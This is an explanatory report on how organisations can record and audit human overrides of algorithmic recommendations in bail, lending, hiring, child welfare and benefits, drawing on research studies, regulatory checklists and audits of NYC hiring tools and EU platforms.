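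Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a trial of this kind with a pretrial risk tool. Seeing the tool's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool, or with a large language model, made them less accurate. The trial used a different tool and a different measure of accuracy from the study of 62 judges, so both results may be right. But the 90% figure is a poor guide to the effects of overrides elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the evidence and conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers still know little about how judges' responses vary.

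### Expert re-review, random approvals and bounds

Most offices cannot randomise their caseload immediately, but they can ask experts to review old files. The bank could give experts the 40 refused applications without the score or the officer's decision. If the experts would have approved 24, many of the refusals look doubtful. However, the experts are also guessing who would have repaid. The bank can test their guesses by mixing in applications for approved loans whose outcome it knows. If the experts reject half the loans that defaulted and half of those that did not, their opinions are very weak evidence about the 40 refusals.

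Agreement among experts can also mislead. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that treats a missing outcome as bad if several reviewers consistently reject the case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a related method in simulations where experts share a bias to different degrees, and the method does well except in its known failure mode. If every loan officer distrusts people who live in hostels, their agreement is evidence only of that shared habit. Re-review is safer for judging what the rules require, as in a benefit claim, than for predicting what somebody will do next year.

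The most direct remedy is to approve a random share of the people whom officers want to refuse. Suppose officers at a larger bank decide to refuse 480 applicants in a year against the system's advice, and the bank approves a random quarter of them. Ten of those 120 borrowers default, or 8.3%. The 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%, which includes the break-even rate, so the bank still would not know whether the refusals lost money. The experiment could also be expensive. If 30% defaulted instead, the 120 loans would cost the bank £216,000, and the people who defaulted would be left with debts and damaged credit records.

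The method requires cases to be chosen at random. An officer who swaps out the applicants she most distrusts would bias the results. In some fields the method is unacceptable, since nobody should leave a random sample of possibly abused children without an investigation. A child protection agency could more safely investigate a few randomly chosen calls that it would normally close.

A change of policy sometimes reveals missing outcomes without a lottery. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025), the economist Alex Albright studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with no clear effect on new arrests. Some of those people might otherwise have stayed in jail, and nobody could have learnt whether they would turn up for court. But a rule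 like this reveals outcomes only for the minor cases it covers.

When none of these methods is available, the bank can report a range, such as the one in the table above, from a loss of £126,000 to a gain of £274,000. This range needs no assumption about the refused applicants, but it is too wide to act on, as such ranges often are. In the study of 62 judges, the share who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that none or all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues extended their line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes for the remaining defendants, the share was at least 87%.

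The bank could narrow its own range by assuming that refused applicants would have defaulted at least as often as approved ones with the same scores. If that rate is 8%, the worst-case loss falls from £126,000 to £94,000. The assumption fails if an officer refuses applicants because of their accents, since those applicants could well be safer borrowers than the people he approves.

### Managers who hired against the test

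*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst), and managers could hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants, because a manager with no green applicants could not have hired any.

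The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made after the companies introduced the test. Half of the workers whose jobs had ended stayed 99 days or less, so the companies cared a great deal about how long people stayed. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than that of others at the same location hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. This evidence is weaker than the bail study's because managers did not receive applicants at random. However, controlling for applicant quality changed the result only slightly.

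The researchers also had outcomes for some applicants whom managers had passed over, because companies hired them in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed about 4% longer, but that difference could be due to chance. A bank could make a similar comparison with refused applicants who came back and got a loan.

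The main weakness was that the data did not include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, this looked like an exception. The result held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely. Recording declined offers would have let the researchers identify these cases.

Frequent overriding was a bad sign among these managers, but it did not indicate how skilled the bail judges were. A regulator therefore can't assume that the people who override most are the ones doing harm.

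### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

The best evidence that overrides can protect people comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate, and since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the tool recommends an investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without one. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros.

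In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones on the workers' screens. Workers declined to investigate 34% of all cases that the tool flagged as mandatory. They declined 43% of the mandatory cases that the correct score would not have flagged, even though declining meant going to a supervisor.

Workers were better still at noticing when a score was too low. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Later outcomes support their judgment. Among the investigated cases in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

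Even a correct score is only a prediction. The study has outcomes only for the calls that workers chose to investigate, so it can't show how many children they missed. Workers also did less well with scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. But the pattern would be hard to explain if they had been following the displayed scores or overriding them at random.

The researchers think it helped that workers could hear the caller's account, could look up the original records, and had learnt the job before the tool existed. New staff who have never worked without a score may not do as well.

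Any office that finds a fault in its system can run this test if it has kept the recommendation as originally shown and enough of the inputs to recalculate it. If the county had overwritten the wrong scores when it repaired the tool, many of those good overrides would have looked like ordinary agreement with the corrected scores.

### Whether overrides fall unequally on groups

An auditor can start by comparing how often reviewers overrode the same recommendation for different groups, counting lenient and harsh overrides separately. In New York City between 2021 and 2023, a pretrial tool recommended release without bail at about the same rate for every racial group, according to the Pretrial Justice Institute (2025). In violent felony cases, judges granted release without bail to 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants.

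A gap that large needs an explanation, but the raw rates don't show its cause. The cases may have involved different charges within the same category, or different judges. The auditor should next compare people with similar scores and charges, then check whether the gap appears within each reviewer's decisions or comes from differences between reviewers.

| | White applicants refused | Black applicants refused |
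|---|---|---|
| Officer A (refuses 5% of each group) | 45 of 900 | 5 of 100 |
| Officer B (refuses 15% of each group) | 15 of 100 | 135 of 900 |
| Total | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

Neither officer treats the two groups differently, yet Black applicants are more than twice as likely to be refused against the system's advice. Checking each officer separately for bias would find none, so the bank would do better to ask why officer B refuses three times as many people.

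Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), Albright estimates that this raised the share of defendants given no money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get no money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

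Most of the racial difference in the new policy's effect arose because judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less. When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the policy, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper also found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. A revised version (Albright 2025) leaves the racial results out of its abstract and conclusion, so they probably deserve less confidence than its main finding, that the recommendations themselves changed what judges did.

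Officers can override at equal rates for each group and still apply unequal standards, so the auditor should also compare outcomes. Suppose 45 of the bank's 60 approvals against advice went to white borrowers and 15 to Black borrowers, and that 13 of the white borrowers (29%) and two of the Black borrowers (13%) defaulted. The officers may have demanded more of Black applicants before making an exception for them. With only 15 Black borrowers, the difference could easily be due to chance. A few very safe borrowers can also lower a group's default rate even if officers applied the same minimum standard to everyone.

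Harsh overrides are harder to compare because their outcomes are missing, but random assignment helps here too. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used random assignment to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York City. It concluded that two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from how judges decided rather than differences in risk. Existing records rarely support this kind of work. US mortgage data include race but not repayment, and the EU's Article 172(3) makes banks track the loans they granted but not the people they refused.

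### When the reviewer has a different goal

All these methods treat an override as harmful if the predicted outcome gets worse, but the reviewer may have been trying to achieve something else. An override can therefore be right even when the prediction is accurate. A benefit officer might decide not to recover an overpayment from a man who is dying, and the office loses the money. A judge might release a defendant whom the tool rates as dangerous, because the law does not permit detention on that charge. Hotline staff may close a high-scoring call because a colleague visited the family last week.

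Angelova and colleagues could largely set this problem aside because the law required the judges they studied to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also checked whether the judges cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. When they weighted each kind by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. They note that sentencing is different because a judge may lawfully pursue several aims.

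An auditor can test whether overrides served a second goal if that goal is measurable. For example, managers might have hired people who would leave sooner because they expected them to work faster. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers.

Reviewers' own goals sometimes influence their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct changed little. A log would have recorded fewer overrides in those weeks, which someone might have mistaken for greater care.

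Mercy is hard to measure, so the reviewer has to record when it is her reason for a decision. The entry could ask whether she thinks the prediction is wrong, or accepts it but has another reason for her decision. For example, officers at a bank with a hardship policy might cite that policy in 20 of their 60 approvals.

| Ground for approval | Loans | Defaults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship policy | 20 | 9 | −£66,000 |
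| Officer thought the score was wrong | 40 | 6 (15%) | −£12,000 |

Most of the £78,000 loss came from a policy the bank chose, so telling the officers to trust the score more would have addressed the wrong problem. The officers' own forecasts did slightly worse than break-even, and six defaults among 40 loans could easily be bad luck.

An officer whose loans go bad has a motive to claim afterwards that she was being merciful, so she should have to record her reason for approving a loan before anyone knows whether it will be repaid. The auditor can check whether the policy allowed those 20 approvals and whether officers showed the same mercy to similar applicants from different groups, but can't judge the approvals by their defaults.

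### The fields each method needs

| Method | What the record must hold |
|---|---|
| Comparing reviewers | Reviewer's code, date and shift, how the case reached the reviewer, score, decision, outcome |
| Randomly hiding recommendations | Whether the reviewer saw the recommendation, decision, outcome |
| Expert re-review | The file as it stood on the day, stored so that experts can read it without the score or the decision |
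| Random approvals | The decision the reviewer wanted, a mark that chance changed it, outcome |
| Bounds | Every decision by direction, with unknown outcomes marked as unknown |
| Recalculating faulty scores | The score as shown, the inputs and the system's version |
| Comparing groups | Direction of the override, score, reviewer's code and the person's group, or a lawful way to link to it |
| Allowing for other goals | Whether the reviewer disputed the prediction or had another ground |

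The housing benefit entry in the previous example already holds most of these. It does not show how the claim reached officer R-0382, so an auditor can't tell whether she made more harmful overrides than her colleagues or merely received harder claims. Software that assigns claims can easily record how it assigned each one. If managers assign claims by judgment, the office could let software assign even a fifth of them at random, so that the auditor could compare officers fairly on those claims.

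## Who should audit the records and who should see them

A benefit office's log contains details of claimants' incomes and timings of its officers' work to the second. Most people should not be able to read it, but if only the office's managers can, nobody else can check what they say about their own reviews. The office could open the log to its internal audit team, an audit firm it pays, the regulator for its sector or university researchers. Each needs different parts of it.

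### Comparing the auditors

| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Access | Cost | What to provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Low, because it has the same employer as the reviewers | Knows the rules and the work | Can see everything | Low enough for monthly checks | Every entry, with reviewers' codes but not their names |
| Paid outside firm | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Knows auditing, but perhaps not benefits law | Whatever the contract allows | High, so probably once a year | Totals for the whole log, and full files for a sample that the firm draws |
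| Sector regulator | High | Knows the law, but may lack technical staff | Can usually demand records | Falls on taxpayers or the industry | Yearly totals from every organisation, and entries when it investigates |
| Researchers | High, if the office cannot block publication | Strong in statistics, weaker on casework | Needs the office's permission or a legal right | Low for the office once the data are ready | Every entry, without names or case numbers, on a secure computer |

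The internal team is the most likely to catch a problem within days, such as a jump in overrides after a fault in the tax data. But it may be reluctant to tell senior managers that the software they bought makes decisions worse. It has more freedom to say so if it reports to the board instead.

An outside firm needs to draw its own sample of files, because the office being audited can otherwise choose those with the fullest notes. The firm should also get the number of decisions from the office's payment system to check that the log is complete.

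A regulator usually has strong legal powers but little time for each organisation. Suppose it supervises 500 lenders and a proper audit takes an inspector ten weeks. Auditing them all every year would take 5,000 weeks of work, or about 110 inspectors. Six inspectors could audit 25 lenders a year, and if every lender sent in yearly totals, the regulator could choose most of the 25 for their worrying figures. It should pick the rest at random, because otherwise a lender can avoid an audit by making its figures look better. The totals would have to include the results of rechecked samples, since override rates alone would not distinguish reviewer A from reviewer B.

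Researchers have produced much of the best evidence on overrides, including the studies of bail judges and of Allegheny County's hotline. They work slowly, so they are better at finding out whether a kind of oversight works than at catching recent faults. They may also fail to get permission, as Eticas did when it offered to audit VioGén from the inside. Even with names removed, a few details can identify a claimant in a small town, so researchers should analyse the entries on the secure computer and take away only their results.

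### The EDPS checklist and how many cases to sample

The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* asks whether an EU institution records and analyses all overrides, audits its decision logs periodically, and has an independent third party audit the system, including the operators' role. It also recommends planting anomalies to measure how accurately and quickly operators respond, if this can be done without affecting their performance or harming anyone.

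The checklist is a self-assessment aid, and the EDPS states that it is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". An institution's answers therefore do not establish whether it obeys the law. The checklist does not specify who should choose the outside auditor or whether anyone outside the institution should see the results.

It does suggest sampling the logs at a defined rate, such as 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. In the benefit office with 10,000 claims a year, a random 10% would be 1,000 files: about 35 overrides, 170 accepted refusals and 795 accepted grants. The auditor would spend most of her time on grants, where mistakes usually do claimants the least harm. She would learn more from just 650 files, made up of 150 overrides, 300 accepted refusals and 200 accepted grants. To estimate the error rate for the whole office, she would weight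 each group's error rate by its share of all claims.

A fixed percentage also works badly for very small and very large organisations. For an office with 300 claims, 10% is 30 files. If two of those contain errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%. For a lender with two million applications, 10% is 200,000 files, far more than experts could read or a precise estimate requires.

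### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Employers that use certain tools to screen applicants or assess staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

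These audits compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups, so they can miss what managers do afterwards. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and managers then interview 40 of the men and 20 of the women who passed. An audit of the tool alone would find no difference, although women were half as likely as men to get an interview.

Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how its staff use the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that New York City's law applies if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached. An employer can decide that its managers give interviews just as much weight and skip the audit, and the city will rarely check that claim. PYMNTS's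 *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* gives this discretion as one reason for the low rate of compliance.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcing the law, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of those may not be breaches, but the gap suggests that the department's staff approved documents without examining them closely enough. They had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

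The city department had no stake in the employers' results, so independence is not enough. A regulator can test its inspectors by having a second team repeat some of their audits without seeing the original findings.

The city also relied on complaints, which applicants can make only if they know an employer used a tool. When the comptroller's auditors phoned the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

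A later state audit raised a similar concern about the city's own software. The city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. But if an agency leaves a tool out of its report, nobody will know to ask for the tool's log.

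### Audits that platforms pay for

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year by a firm they choose and pay. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared four of the first audit reports, focusing on recommendations, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data in advertising. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

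The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical in their methods and conclusions, perhaps because Meta runs both platforms with the same controls. But the platforms have different users, and the reports don't show whether the auditors looked for differences.

How auditors handled missing evidence is more worrying. KPMG wrote that it could not get enough evidence to tell whether users' choices had properly changed TikTok's recommendations throughout the period, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors stated that they had checked "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform distinguished minors from adults, but they gave no accuracy figure, and YouTube received a positive conclusion. A platform that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to hire auditors who are less open about what they could not check.

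Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions, so the confidential parts may describe better methods. Their main criticism is that the firms mostly inspected documents, settings and interfaces, which can show that a control exists but not whether it works over time. That criticism would still apply to many audits of human review, such as one that only confirms that the benefit office has an override button and a training course.

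Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms from the outside with simulated users. For example, an auditor could create accounts for people aged 14 to 17 and people aged 18 to 25 with the same interests, run them for 20 days and compare the advertisements they receive. An auditor could test an office in much the same way with seeded cases. They also suggest that researchers could verify the work of paid auditors. That would be fairly cheap for the benefit office, because researchers could recheck 50 of the 650 sampled files and report how often they disagreed with the audit firm.

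### The 2027 joint action on recruitment

On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board announced that its 2027 joint action would examine automated decisions in recruitment, covering both AI and other tools that screen candidates. It will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. National data protection authorities can choose whether to take part.

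The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework* describes how authorities in these joint actions work on the same topic in their own countries and then pool the results. If the authorities ask employers the same questions, their findings should be easier to compare than those of the platform audits. They will need to ask about the first round of rejections as well as the shortlist.

### What the affected person should see

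A person who has been refused a job or a benefit, and not only an auditor, should be able to see the record of her case. She knows things about her own circumstances that no auditor does. The woman in the housing benefit case, for example, would see at once that the salary in the tax record came from a job she had lost.

A claimant's copy of the record should include the automated recommendation, the facts it relied on, the action the officer took and when, the reasons, and the final decision. It can leave out the officer's name, other people's data and any details that would help someone cheat a fraud check. It should include the time the officer spent on the file, even though that could embarrass the office. If an officer refused her claim six seconds after opening it, she needs to know that to argue that nobody read it. The officer should be able to add an explanation.

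People also need to receive the record in time to use it in an appeal. In Spain, firms have 30 working days, or six weeks, to answer existing workers' requests about workplace algorithms (Rijo, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*, 2026). If a benefit office took as long and claimants had one month to appeal, the record would arrive after the deadline. The office could avoid this by having its software attach the record to every refusal letter.

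### How audits can harm reviewers

An officer who knows that her employer times every file may work to produce acceptable times. The checklist's suggestions could add to this pressure. It lists override frequency and error detection as possible performance indicators, recommends reporting such measures to management, and includes a question on whether the institution measures operators' average reaction time. These measures are reasonable for a whole office, but managers could easily turn them into targets for individuals.

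Such targets are unfair as well as harmful because each officer makes few overrides. Suppose officers override 5% of claims on average. An officer with 200 claims would make about ten overrides, but chance alone could easily produce anything from four to 16. A manager who questions everyone with fewer than seven will put pressure on some officers whose judgment is no different from their colleagues', and the safest response for those officers is to find a few more claims to change.

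Officers may also take the blame for failures that they had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. She drew on accidents such as Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

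An intervention record could make this worse. If the officer in the housing benefit case had accepted the refusal, the log would have shown her code next to a wrongful decision, but not the names of the people who bought the software, put the employer's letter in another folder or set the caseload at 60 claims a day.

The checklist recommends that failures lead to reviews of the whole system and "not scapegoating". It also recommends limits on workload and the power to halt a system without reprisal. These are good protections, but they do not cover what should happen to a reviewer who is at fault. Reviewers hold considerable power over other people's lives, and a family that lost its home because an officer invented a reason would rightly expect the officer to face consequences.

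Aviation's protections for crews exclude deliberate acts and crimes, and a similar limit would be reasonable here. An office could use its log freely to improve training, screens and caseloads, but use it to discipline officers only for deliberate misconduct, such as false entries, or for serious carelessness that continues after a warning. Before blaming an officer, the office should check that she had the time, information and authority to make a better decision. She should be able to see her own entries and answer any criticism of them.

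Replacing officers' names with codes gives them some protection, but less in a small team. If only one officer works on Saturdays, her manager can identify her from the dates. The internal auditors could hold the list that matches codes to names and give managers only team totals, unless the auditors find evidence of misconduct.

### Holding the firm accountable

Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026). In a June 2026 draft, the FSB lists the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among common misconceptions about AI. It also warns that firms may overlook critical issues if nobody is clearly accountable.

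The FSB's draft offers 12 practices as a menu to help boards and senior managers (FSB, 2026). One is to define clear roles and responsibilities (Linklaters, *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the recommendations.

One of the draft's case studies describes a large bank that processes millions of payments a day and has an AI agent that proposes rules for detecting fraud. Staff review each new rule before the bank uses it. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB reports that it contributed to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses. Reviewing rules seems much more realistic than reviewing every payment. But the loss figure does not show how many honest payments the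 rules blocked or whether staff ever reject a proposed rule, and the bank's board would need to know both to judge the arrangement.

This approach reduces the risk of a moral crumple zone, because the board controls the software, the staffing and the targets. Human review is still needed. In October 2026 the FSB called for clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

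Accountability also depends on managers knowing what their regulator expects. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that recent findings on AI from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority do little to clarify those expectations. A bank could appoint a senior manager for AI, hold regular board meetings about it and still not know whether its loan officers' overrides lose money.

Making a bank's board accountable settles who should answer for bad reviews, but a woman refused a loan also needs to know about her own application. Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* points out that governance, monitoring and human oversight do not always show why a firm was justified in relying on a particular AI output. The board also cannot answer for the bank's reviews without totals from the log, so firm-level accountability still depends on records of individual cases.

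### When records are missing

If an organisation loses nothing by having no record, poor reviewers and their employers are better off without one, because a logged review time of two seconds proves that nobody read the file, while a missing entry proves very little. A regulator could remove this advantage by presuming, when a record is missing, that no real review took place unless the organisation shows otherwise.

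The organisation should have to prove that its staff did more than a symbolic check, because it designs the log and controls the evidence. A driver or claimant usually cannot prove that nobody read her file. The Amsterdam appeal court came close to applying this rule in 2023, when it ruled against Uber in the cases of three drivers because the company had not shown that its staff's checks were more than symbolic.

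The presumption would sometimes be unfair, because a server failure could erase a careful officer's entry, and a small charity may have worse systems than a bank. Organisations should be able to rely on other evidence, such as emails or a note of an interview, as Uber could for the fourth driver. The presumption should also end with the required retention period, or organisations would have to keep personal data forever.

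The pattern of missing entries can help separate accidents from concealment. Suppose the benefit office refused 1,750 of its 10,000 claims, and entries are missing for 300 of the 10,000. If the entries were lost at random, about 52 of them would be for refusals. If 240 are for refusals, a server failure is an unlikely explanation, unless it hit a team that handles mostly refusals.

Deliberate destruction of records justifies a harsher response. US federal courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party if it intended to keep them from its opponent. Requiring proof of intent would be too demanding for ordinary gaps in a review log, because an outsider can rarely prove it and many organisations will never have created the missing entry.

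The consequence should match the presumption, which is that nobody reviewed the woman's claim, not that she was entitled to housing benefit. The office should treat the original refusal as solely automated for legal purposes and promptly have a different officer decide the claim again. If it had stopped an existing benefit, it should restore the payments until the new decision.

When an entry is missing, the presumption that no review took place should count against the office, not the officer. She did not build the log and may have no other way to prove that she read the file. Organisations may also respond by generating entries instead of reviewing cases, so an entry should not create a presumption that a review took place. The auditor would still have to compare the entry with the file.
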